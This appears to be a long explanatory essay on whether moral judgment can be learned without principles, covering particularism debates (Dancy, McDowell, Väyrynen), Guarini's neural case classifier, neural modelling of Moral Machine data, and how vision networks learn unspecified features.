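Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, argues that people's ability to learn this difference does not prove that right acts share a common pattern. He relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who learns the word "bird" picks up properties of typical birds, such as flying, feathers and wings. A penguin cannot fly, but it has enough of the other properties to count as a bird. Rosch's experiments support the theory, since people take longer to identify a penguin as a bird than a robin. Someone might learn "right" in the same way, from typical right acts.

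This reply shows that learners don't have to find one property common to every case. But they still need a pattern, because "has enough of the following properties" is itself a rule in descriptive terms, and a simple one for a machine to learn. The reply also fits badly with Dancy's own holism. If recognising a right act means counting its typical properties, then each property always counts in the same direction, as atomists claim.

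Tsu adds a reply based on the logician Jeff Horty's work on default reasoning. A person who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. On this view, mastering the concept of a bird means knowing such defaults and what defeats them, and birds need not all share a property. Schroeder uses Horty's work for nearly the opposite purpose. Horty's logic represents enablers, defeaters and intensifiers using general principles about which defaults defeat which. If moral reasons work like this, they are holistic but still follow a system that a learner could acquire.

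Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument starts from the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. They say it would be incredible for people to apply "right" so consistently if right acts were only "a mess" at the descriptive level. Tsu answers that people use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. This example doesn't fully answer the argument, because there are only two minerals to learn. If new kinds of right act keep turning up, people's consistency about them needs some other explanation. It is harder to answer Tsu's further objection that things count as similar only under some measure of similarity, and that the argument doesn't specify one.

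### Patterns that nobody can state

Jay Garfield, another critic Tsu discusses, thinks that creatures with limited minds could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. Nobody has produced a short and clear account of what games have in common, let alone right acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people may grasp a pattern without being able to state it. Tsu responds that they need to explain how anyone could learn a pattern too complex for anyone to state, and that scepticism is reasonable until they do.

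Machine learning shows in outline how people could learn a pattern they cannot state. Face-recognition systems, for example, learn through many small adjustments to a network's weights, which can produce a rule with millions of terms that no person could summarise. A pattern is learnable if some practicable procedure leads from examples to correct answers about new cases. It is statable if a person could write it down briefly enough to use. Garfield's argument depends on every learnable pattern being statable, and face recognition is a counterexample. People's brains may not learn as artificial networks do, but the example still answers the objection that nobody could see how such learning was possible at all.

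The distinction also affects an argument for particularism that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Brilliant philosophers have searched for moral principles for centuries without reaching agreement, and the simplest explanation may be that there are none to find. Their failure is good evidence that no short principle works, but much weaker evidence against a pattern too long for anyone to write down, because philosophers were not looking for one. Some patterns are easier to state than to learn. Under the odd-number rule, if all combinations of features are equally common, no single feature makes a "wrong" verdict more likely, so a learner that starts by looking for individually helpful features has none to find.

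A learner may not need a general rule before it judges a case. In *Moral particularism and transduction*, Gilbert Harman (2005) asks whether someone could reasonably accept a moral judgment about one case without first accepting a general principle, even a tacit one that language can't express. He compares this with transduction, in which a learner goes directly from old cases to particular new ones. Results in statistical learning theory show that transduction can work better than forming a generalisation and then applying it, so Harman thinks it can be reasonable in ethics too. He says it is a difficult empirical question whether people actually reason this way. Transduction needs no general principle, but the old cases still have to bear on the new one in some regular way.

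In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that such regularity is necessary, though they accept that holism may be true. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from practical wisdom, the capacity to reach moral knowledge reliably across a full range of new circumstances. They argue that nobody could have this capacity unless a finite number of considerations served as reasons and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways. A person who knows that one particular act is wrong relies only on a default principle, such as "Lying is wrong, other things being equal", but full practical wisdom requires at least an implicit grasp of principles without exceptions.

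Critics reply that no actual person is that wise. Moral skill may cover a wide range of situations and still fail in utterly new ones, in which case it requires less order than McKeever and Ridge suppose. This reply seems right about people, and it makes the argument more useful for judging machines. Someone who expects a system to do well everywhere has to assume everything that McKeever and Ridge assume, but someone who hopes only that it will do well in familiar kinds of situation needs to assume only that those situations are orderly.

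Richard Holton's "principled particularism" holds that no finite set of principles captures all moral truths. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Principled Ethics* lists it among five forms of particularism that McKeever and Ridge target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selim Berker argues that particularists must go further and deny that any finite formula takes the reasons in a case to its verdict. Berker counts this against them, since it becomes unclear what "counting in favour" could mean. If Holton's view or the one Berker attributes to particularists were true, a trained network would presumably get some cases wrong, because it is a finite formula. It could still be right about nearly all the cases people meet, and a human brain is finite too. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) brought neural networks into this dispute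 to test what moral learning requires.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell is the most influential source of the idea of shapelessness. McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require. The kind person is aware of the requirement and acts for that reason, whereas McDowell regards the courage of a lioness defending her cubs as blind instinct. McDowell (1981) considers someone who has a long list of the things to which a community applies an evaluative term, all described in non-evaluative language. There may be no way to group exactly those things together in that language. If so, nobody could use the list to master the term and apply it to new cases, and seeing why the things belong together may require understanding the term itself.

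McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, a theory of moral language. According to Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists hold that a word like "cruel" has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and that someone could master the first without the second. Tsu illustrates McDowell's opposing view with an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful costumes and dances in front of his aged parents. Chinese observers recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they are called "piety". McDowell thinks that competence with such words depends on a shared "form of life", which includes people's sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable. If so, what unites pious acts may be how competent people respond to them,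 and a learner would have to understand those people as well as the acts.

Debbie Roberts, whom Väyrynen quotes, goes further than McDowell, who said only that pious or cruel acts need not have a non-evaluative pattern. If they had one, an outsider could learn to copy how insiders use "pious" or "cruel" without engaging with their values. Roberts finds this implausible and takes shapelessness, the lack of such a pattern, to explain why.

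Väyrynen thinks philosophers have made too much of shapelessness. He separates two claims that go by that name. The modest one is that the meaning of "cruel" contains no non-evaluative rule for applying the word. The strong one is that cruel acts have no real similarity that people could express in independently intelligible non-evaluative terms, even after every kind of inquiry. Examples like Little's support only the modest claim, which allows that somebody might still discover what cruel acts have in common. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong claim in the literature.

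He also doubts that shapelessness is specific to morality. It may be equally impossible to say what painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have had notorious trouble analysing even "horse" and "red". If moral words are shapeless only in the way that "horse" is, this is no special obstacle to machine learning, since image-recognition systems sort pictures of horses very well. Some apparent shapelessness also comes from context. Old redwoods and old bumblebees are not the same age, but it is easy to say what "old" means for either group. Similarly, once a hiring committee has settled which qualities make a good philosopher and how much each matters, an observer has a decent chance of predicting its view of the next candidate.

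Language models seem to offer a test of the outsider claim, but insiders wrote the text they are trained on. A model has not grown up among people who praise and blame one another, so if it can extend "cruel" to kinds of cruelty its training text doesn't describe, an outsider has apparently done what Roberts thought impossible. Yet that text contains evaluative words in many settings, together with the accusations, excuses and apologies that go with them. McDowell's doubt was about learning from descriptions that leave evaluation out, so he could say that the model has absorbed some of the insiders' outlook from their writing, and its success would not count against him.

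A fairer test would use a network that had never processed evaluative language. Researchers would show it recordings or neutral descriptions of events, each labelled only "cruel" or "not cruel". They might train it on kicks and insults, then test it on forgotten invitations. The descriptions would need plenty of irrelevant detail, because short test stories tend to single out what matters.

If the network matched the insiders on many such cases, that would count strongly against Roberts's claim. Its weights are only numbers, so they would specify the insiders' grouping, at least for those cases, without moral words. Defenders of strong shapelessness could not dismiss the specification just because it was too complex for anyone to grasp, since Väyrynen notes that complexity alone does not make a term shapeless. They could still say that a mass of numbers is not an intelligible similarity.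 If the network failed, the cause might be too few examples or a poor design, so researchers would also need to train it on a non-moral word that is hard to define, such as "painful", and see whether it did better.

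## Two experiments in which people chose the features

Jonathan Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles. To examine this suggestion, the philosopher Marcello Guarini built a network called the Moral Case Classifier, which he describes in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). In every case, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Six phrases describe possible motives, such as revenge, and eight describe consequences, such as freedom from an imposed burden or the suffering of many innocent people. The network receives a distinct numerical code for each phrase instead of the English words.

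The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. It takes in a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the activity of the hidden units to the context units, which feed it back when the next phrase arrives. The context units work as a short-term memory, so the network still has a trace of "Jill" when the code for "kills" comes in. Training pushes the output towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones.

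Guarini compared two ways of training. In straight training, the target output stays at zero until the network has the whole case. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case as it comes in. It might give one verdict on learning that Jill killed Jack in self-defence and another on learning that many innocent people suffered as a result. Subcase training was always faster, and it trained some networks that straight training could not. It also gives the network more help, because a target that changes after a particular phrase indicates that the phrase matters.

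When a network takes in phrases one by one, its verdict can depend on their order. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared a network that was sensitive to order with one that was not. The order-sensitive network had advantages in learning and in coping with noise, so dependence on order, though a flaw, may be a side effect of something useful.

Guarini trained the Moral Case Classifier on 59 cases and tested it on 267 new ones. He gives no overall score for the new cases, but he reports the results for about a quarter of them. In 33, one person killed another and gained freedom from an imposed burden as a result, and the network classified all of these as impermissible. In another 33, one person gained the same freedom by allowing another to die, and the network classified all of these as permissible. The training set contained only four cases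 of each kind.

Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that an earlier network of Guarini's, trained on 22 cases, was "relatively good" at classifying 38 others. But it could become biased for or against one sex unless each training case about Jack had a matching case about Jill. Matching the cases keeps the network from using sex as a shortcut, but, as with race, someone first has to decide that sex is morally irrelevant.

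### Killing to escape a burden

The contrast between killing and allowing to die comes from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared disconnecting yourself from him with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini takes no side on this. He trained the network to classify cases like the violinist's as permissible and killing to escape a burden as impermissible, then examined whether it still represented the two kinds of case as similar.

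Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden units, which defines a point in 24-dimensional space. Nobody had specified which cases were alike, but training had arranged these points in an orderly way. Guarini used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Along the main direction, the permissible cases lay at one end and the impermissible cases at the other. Killing to escape a burden lay on the impermissible side.

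He also measured how far this case was from each group as a whole, using the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the case's position, *μ* is the centre of the group, and *Σ* describes how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, *D* is the distance from the centre divided by the group's standard deviation. A point 10 units from the centre of a group with a standard deviation of 5 has a *D* of 2. If the same point is 6 units from the centre of a second group with a standard deviation of 2, its *D* from that group is 3, so it counts as closer to the first group. On this measure, killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network's output classified it as impermissible.

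To explain this, Guarini tested the two features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never trained on that sentence as a complete case. He then replaced the action with a code the network had never encountered, so that the case amounted to "Jill *blank* Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible. Killing therefore seems to move a case towards impermissible, and freedom from a burden towards permissible. The arrangement of the other cases supports this reading. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

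Guarini concludes that each feature keeps its direction throughout the network but changes in strength. The weights leading into the hidden units make freedom from the burden outweigh killing, while those leading to the output do the opposite. He describes the network as containing implicit contributory standards. They are contributory in a weak sense because they fix a feature's direction but not its strength. They are implicit because the network cannot state them or reason with them, though another system might extract them and do both. A person whose mind worked similarly might condemn an act immediately, then reflect and be surprised by how much it resembles acts they accept.

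### What a holist can answer

These results count most clearly against what Guarini calls ultra holism, the view that a combination such as killing to escape a burden affects the verdict only as an indivisible whole. A learner could not generalise from such a whole, because cases resemble each other by sharing parts. Dancy's holism is more moderate. He accepts that a feature can count for or against an act by default, though other features may reverse or cancel its effect. A moderate holist can say that killing counts against an act by default and that nothing in this network's small set of phrases reverses it. Guarini warns that his findings may not hold for more complex systems.

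He also argues against moderate holism without relying on the network. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people inside will die unless someone kills him. In a second version, wounding him gravely would be enough, and in a third, someone need only ask him to exert himself a little. Killing the man is morally more like wounding him than like asking him to move. This would be hard to explain if saving many lives cancelled the case against killing, so killing apparently still counts against the act even if the act is permissible. The argument is convincing about killing, but holism requires only that some features change direction, and the funny remark at a funeral is a better candidate.

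A holist can question the tests too. Dancy thinks one can't discover what a feature contributes by isolating it, because its contribution may depend on whatever was removed. The bare sentence "Jack kills Jill" and the blank action both isolate a feature in this way. Guarini proposes to isolate a feature only from the other reasons in a case and to keep the conditions that enable or disable it. He admits that this works only if none of those other reasons is itself an enabler or disabler. Subcase training may also have encouraged the result, since it teaches the network how the verdict changes as each phrase is added.

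The finding about distance is weaker evidence than the tests of single features. The measure divides distance by a group's spread, so even distant cases can count as close to a widely spread group. The permissible cases might therefore have seemed closer only because they were more varied. Guarini concedes that another measure might give different results, but he replies that people who believe in indivisible wholes would still have to explain how cases can be more or less alike on any measure.

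Guarini thinks the truth may lie between the two sides. Perhaps morality can be learned only because features tend strongly to count one way, but can't be stated because the list of exceptions is too long. A machine might still be able to use such a list. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he notes that the operating system Debian 4.0 contained over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about 1,000 printed volumes. He doesn't claim that the Moral Case Classifier shows that morality is like this, and the classifier is far too simple to show it.

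### Fifteen million choices about a driverless car

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to find out what a theory of people's moral choices had missed. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It collected roughly 40 million decisions from over 200 countries. The researchers used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, either by staying in its lane or by swerving. Each group was drawn from 20 kinds of character, including girls, old women, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. They could be crossing legally, illegally or where there was no crossing signal.

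The researchers first built a simple model by hand. It gives each side of the road a value:

*v* = Σ *uᵢnᵢ* + Σ *λₘfₘ*

The first sum multiplies the number of characters of each kind, *nᵢ*, by the worth that people seem to attach to one of them, *uᵢ*. The second adds the strength *λₘ* of every moral principle that applies to that side, with *fₘ* equal to 1 if the principle applies and 0 if it doesn't. The two principles were one against swerving and one against saving people who were crossing illegally. The higher a side's value relative to the other side's, the higher the predicted probability that people will save it. Fitting the model means estimating just 22 numbers.

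Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network with 42 inputs: 20 for the characters on each side, one for the car's lane and one for the crossing signal. It had over 3,000 adjustable numbers and did worse than the simple model when data were scarce. With enough data it did better, predicting 76.8% of decisions in dilemmas it had not trained on, against 75.6% for the simple model. People's choices therefore contained some regularity that was not in the simple model, but one could not tell from the network's score what it was.

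The usual way to find out would be to look at the dilemmas where the model's predictions are furthest from people's choices. But with so many dilemmas, the largest errors are often due to chance. Suppose people's choices follow a true pattern *f* plus random noise with variance *σ*², and let *g* be the model's prediction. The model's average squared error is then the average of (*f* − *g*)² plus *σ*², and only the first term depends on the model. Comparing *g* with the network's predictions instead removes the noise term but adds the network's own errors, which shrink as the data grow.

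In one dilemma, the car is heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% is almost certainly a fault in the data. This was the simple model's largest error, and revising the model to correct it would have made the model worse.

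The largest disagreement between the simple model and the network concerned a car that could stay in its lane and kill a human crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 70% of participants would kill the human, while the network predicted 27%, close to the actual 30%. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the difference in worth between a human and an animal. The researchers therefore added a principle of saving humans over animals. A second cluster of disagreements showed that the model also needed a preference for the young over the old.

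These are two of six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers built into the dilemmas. The other four are male versus female, fit versus fat, high versus low status, and larger versus smaller groups. Agrawal and colleagues added all six, then repeated the comparison with the network. In later rounds they added more contrasts, including ones for pregnant women and doctors, as well as combinations of the contrasts with the car's lane and the crossing signal.

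| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Worth of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both together | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The added features let the readable model correctly predict 12 more decisions in every 1,000. People disagree about the same dilemmas, so even someone who knew the majority's answer to every dilemma in the data would predict only 80.4% of decisions. The features closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's earlier accuracy and that limit, which made it as accurate as the network.

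An automatic search for features began with 1,562 candidates, including two-way and three-way combinations of the original features, and discarded those that made no clear difference. The remaining 181 gave an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below that of the six contrasts. The search could not find the contrast between humans and animals because that contrast depends on all 20 kinds of character at once, and the search was limited to combinations of three. Supplying the six contrasts as extra inputs improved the network when it had little data but not when it had a lot, which suggests that with enough data it had already learned them, including the one between humans and animals, without being given them.

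### Predicting choices that nobody need defend

The later rounds revealed three subtler effects. Agrawal and colleagues tested these in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants, recording their predictions before collecting the data. People protected criminals less than other humans. When the car was heading for someone crossing legally and could hit a dog instead, 65% saved a criminal and 88% saved a homeless man. The difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons between criminals and other people.

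A second effect concerned children who cross illegally. In one Moral Machine dilemma, 64% of participants saved a boy who was crossing illegally rather than an old man. When each side also included an adult man, only 52% saved the boy's side. Perhaps people excuse children for crossing illegally but don't excuse the adults with them. The new experiment found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where the researchers had predicted one. The third effect arose when there was no crossing signal. People treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but were less inclined to treat a woman or an athlete that way. The experiment confirmed all the predictions about this effect.

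These features help to predict verdicts but do not necessarily justify them. Few people would say that an athlete deserves the benefit of the doubt more than a large person does, and participants who favoured athletes may not have known it. The method finds whatever influences people's choices, including their prejudices.

### What the inputs had already settled

Guarini acknowledges that he gave his network the features it was supposed to use. He illustrates the limits of this approach with two cases. In one, Jack rapes Jill, and in the other, Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions share no feature, but both acts violate someone's autonomy. A network that has only the stated features can't detect this similarity. Guarini suggests that a separate system might infer that autonomy is at stake and add it to the description, but the network would also have to be trained on cases that mention autonomy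 to use this information.

Choosing a code can also mean taking a side on the question people disagree about. For example, one could argue that disconnecting yourself from the violinist is killing him rather than allowing him to die. Whoever writes the case for Guarini's network has to enter one code or the other, so the network can't evaluate that argument. It then only has to learn how much weight to give killing and how to combine it with motives and consequences.

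The other network's 42 inputs describe a Moral Machine dilemma completely, but only because the experiment's designers built the dilemmas from those elements. The network could group the characters into humans and animals, but its inputs, like the form about Tom's letter, had no place for other facts, such as whether one pedestrian had pushed another into the road. People also had to examine the disagreements between the models and name the features responsible. Agrawal and colleagues consider this human step a protection against shortcuts like those of medical image systems that learned to rely on details specific to a hospital. They suggest that later work could automate the step.

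Neither experiment tested moral sensitivity, which *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) describes as a practical skill that no set of rules can capture. Graff considers a healthcare robot that must decide whether to alert a patient's family. The decision may depend on whether the relatives are overbearing or appropriately concerned, and concern can show in what they say, their tone of voice or how often they visit. A designer could add an input for "appropriately concerned", but someone would still have to listen to the family and decide what to enter.

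## How layered networks learn visual features nobody specified

The networks in both experiments started from features that people had chosen. Computer vision researchers once took much the same approach. A digital picture is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and if a dog in the picture moves slightly to the left, many of those numbers change. Researchers therefore wrote procedures that turned the numbers into more stable features, then trained a classifier on those features. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly brightness changes in several directions within each cell. The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) picks out distinctive points and describes the brightness changes around them in a way that stays much the same when someone enlarges or rotates the picture.

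Hand-designed features still depended partly on data. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that the designers of HOG tuned its settings through experiments on pictures of pedestrians. But people had decided in advance to measure the direction of brightness changes.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with networks that learned directly from pixels. The training set contained 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Entrants could make five guesses about each test picture, and a picture counted as an error only if all five were wrong. Their winning entry, which combined seven networks and used extra training pictures from 2011, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which did not use a network of this kind, had an error rate of 26.2%. With five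 networks and only the 2012 pictures, Krizhevsky and his colleagues had an error rate of 16.4%.

### From pixels to an answer

These were convolutional networks, which pass small grids of weights, called filters, over an image. A 3 × 3 filter might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products.

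Suppose every row of a small grey picture has the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, so the picture is dark on the left and bright on the right. When the filter covers the first three columns, each row contributes −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. One step to the right, it covers the values 1, 1, 9, and each row contributes −1 + 0 + 9 = 8, for a total of 24. The next step also gives 24, and the last gives 0. The output (0, 24, 24, 0) is high only around the edge. Brightening every pixel by the same amount would not change the output, because the filter's weights add up to zero.

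The next step is non-linear and replaces every negative number with zero. If the picture were bright on the left instead, the filter would give −24, which becomes 0. This step makes stacking layers useful, because a stack of purely linear layers can only do what a single linear layer can. For example, a unit in the second layer might respond to both kinds of vertical edge by adding this filter's output to that of its mirror image. The two outputs would be 24 and −24, which cancel out, but the non-linear step changes the −24 to 0, so the sum is 24 whichever side is bright.

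Another unit in the second layer might add the outputs for a vertical edge and a neighbouring horizontal edge, then subtract 30. If both edges are present, the result is 24 + 24 − 30 = 18. If only one is present, the result is −6, which becomes 0. The unit therefore responds to corners. Many networks also keep only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of an edge matter less. Units in higher layers draw on larger areas of the picture, and the last layer turns their activity into a probability for each category.

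### How the filters arise

Nobody types in the −1s and 1s. The network Zeiler and Fergus trained had 96 filters in its first layer, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, and training set all the weights. The label on a picture shows only how wrong the final answer was, so the program has to work out how much each earlier weight contributed to the error. It does this by backpropagation, which starts at the last layer and goes down one layer at a time. Let *δⱼ* be the rate at which the error grows as the total in unit *j* rises, before the non-linear step. If that total is positive, then

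*δⱼ* = Σ *wⱼₖδₖ*

where the sum covers the units *k* that unit *j* feeds into, and *wⱼₖ* is the weight of each connection. If the total is negative, *δⱼ* is zero, because the non-linear step has blocked the unit's influence. The program then changes the weight on each input *xᵢ* by −*ηδⱼxᵢ*, where *η* is the step size.

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra, and a higher output from some filter would have made "zebra" more probable. Let *δ* be −0.1 and *η* be 0.01. A weight over a pixel of brightness 9 then rises by 0.009, while a weight over a pixel of brightness 1 rises by 0.001. Other photographs may push both weights up or down together. But if edges of this kind keep helping, the difference between the weights grows, and the filter comes to resemble an edge. A filter has the same weights wherever it is in the picture, so the program adds up the adjustments from every position.

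The label "zebra" does not specify edges or stripes. Networks learn to detect features like these because the categories have so much in common. Edges help to identify nearly everything, and a unit that responds to dogs' faces helps with more than a hundred breeds. Training therefore adjusts the weights towards such units on thousands of photographs, whereas it adjusts them towards a feature that helps with one photograph only on that photograph. Researchers trained the network InceptionV1 only to classify images, and *Curve Detectors*, a study of that network, notes that training contained no explicit incentive to form meaningful units.

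Zeiler and Fergus found that having enough layers matters more than having any particular one. They removed layers from their copy of the 2012 network and retrained it. The full copy had a five-guess error rate of 18.1%. The rate rose only to 22.1% without two of the middle layers and to 22.4% without two of the last layers, but it rose to 50.1% without all four.

### What researchers found in the layers

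Zeiler and Fergus took the nine pictures that activated each unit most strongly and traced which parts of each picture the unit had responded to. They did this by setting every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and running the network's operations approximately in reverse, down to the pixels. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, those in the third to textures such as mesh patterns, and those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Some units in the fifth layer responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses. The lower layers settled early in training, while the upper ones took 40 to 50 passes through the data.

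The features were also useful for pictures from other collections. Zeiler and Fergus kept the trained layers fixed and trained only a new final layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. With 60 training pictures per category, the network reached 74.2% accuracy, against 55.2% for the best earlier method, and six pictures per category were enough to beat that method. A simple classifier did better with features from higher layers, reaching 24.6% with the first layer's, 65.6% with the fifth's and 71.7% with the seventh's. But on the PASCAL pictures, which often show several objects at once, the network did worse than the leading method, averaging 79.0% against 82.2%.

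Pictures of what activates a unit don't explain how the network computes that unit's response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between units in InceptionV1. Some units respond to curves at a particular angle, using input from units in an earlier layer that respond to simpler curves. At each point along the curve, earlier units with a matching angle have positive weights and raise the later unit's output, while those with the opposite angle lower it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by writing the weights for such detectors by hand. Their artificial units responded to curves of many sizes and angles much as the learned ones did, which is strong evidence for the account.

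Olah and colleagues also traced more complex features. One unit detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its area and windows at the top. The network has separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right, which suppress each other over several layers and then feed into units that respond to both. A cruder network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The researchers had not expected some of the features, such as units that respond to fine detail on one side and little detail on the other. These apparently help to find the boundary of an object against a blurred background.

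### Where the hierarchy is too tidy

The progression from edges to objects has many exceptions. One unit in the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network responded to pictures that seemed to have nothing in common, until the visualisation showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects. The most active feature is also not always the one that affects the classification most. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel with a grey square did more to change the classification. Networks also tend to rely on texture more than people do.

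A unit may also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. InceptionV1 has a unit for cars in one layer but spreads that information in the next layer over units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing units in this way lets the network use fewer of them. A layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles, so the network can store extra features as combinations of units. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

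The features researchers see depend partly on how they visualise the network. According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), visualisations based on real pictures tend to show edges in the lower layers, but those based only on the network's weights may not. Designers also influence the features. After inspecting the first two layers of the 2012 network, Zeiler and Fergus made its filters smaller and moved them in shorter steps, which preserved more information and reduced errors. They chose a structure in which features such as edges and dogs' faces could develop without being specified.

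### Learning without labels

The label-trained networks needed over a million pictures that people had sorted into categories. Self-supervised networks can develop useful features without this sorting. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights on about 1.7 billion pictures, most of them from Instagram. Their program cuts two large pieces and eight small ones from each picture and trains the network to give matching outputs for pieces of the same picture. The pieces may differ in scale and position, so matching them favours features that reflect what the picture shows. The program also hides patches of the picture, and the network has to predict how a slowly updated copy of itself represents them. The network could make its outputs match by giving the same output for every picture, so the program also rewards outputs that are spread apart.

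Siméoni and colleagues then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier, which takes weighted sums of the features, on ImageNet's labels. Its top prediction was correct for 88.4% of pictures. The seven networks of 2012 scored 63.3% on that measure, and the best label-trained network in the comparison scored 89.5% under a slightly different procedure. On ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of photographs, DINOv3 scored 79.0% and the same label-trained network scored 74.3%.

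People still influenced what DINOv3 learned. Siméoni and colleagues selected the pictures from a pool of 17 billion, partly by looking for ones that resembled existing research collections. A tenth of the training steps used ImageNet pictures without their labels. In shorter runs, training on the selected pictures gave 87.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the unselected pool, so selection helped, but most of the ability did not depend on it.

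Video can provide the training signal too. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) hide parts of a video or picture and train a network to predict their representations, with the error

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *tᵢ*|

where *n* is the number of hidden patches, *pᵢ* is the predicted representation of a patch, and *tᵢ* is the one that a second copy of the network computes from the complete input. With the network frozen, a small classifier reached 85.5% on ImageNet. On a set of videos that tests the recognition of actions, it reached 77.7%, against 71.1% for DINOv3, which had trained on still pictures.

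The prediction task affects which features a network develops. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues extended the prediction error to the visible patches, an early version of their network became much better at marking out objects within a scene, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.2% to 72.6%. Applying the error at intermediate layers as well as at the top raised accuracy to 80.8%.

Labels still make some categories easier to find. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with a label-trained network of the same design. It tests whether any single number in a network's representation can distinguish a broad class, such as birds or furniture, from everything else. By the paper's threshold, such a number existed for nine of 12 classes in DINOv2 and 11 in the label-trained network. The benefits of self-supervision also depend on the type of image. On photographs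 of industrial defects, *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found little difference between frozen features from DINOv3 and label-trained ones, although DINOv3's improved more with further training.

### Comparison with human vision

People's labels may also be more detailed than a network needs. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on the ImageNet photographs with between two and 64 categories instead of 1,000. To make the categories, they took an existing network's representations of the photographs, found the directions in which these varied most, and split the photographs in half along each direction, so that three splits gave eight categories.

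The researchers compared the trained networks with people by checking which pictures each treats as similar. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how different a network's two representations were, then checked whether ranking the pairs by this difference matched a ranking based on human data. The human data included brain scans of eight people and 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Networks trained on eight categories matched the brain scans at least as well as those trained on 1,000. The eight-category networks also matched the odd-one-out judgments better than any other network in the comparison, including self-supervised ones.

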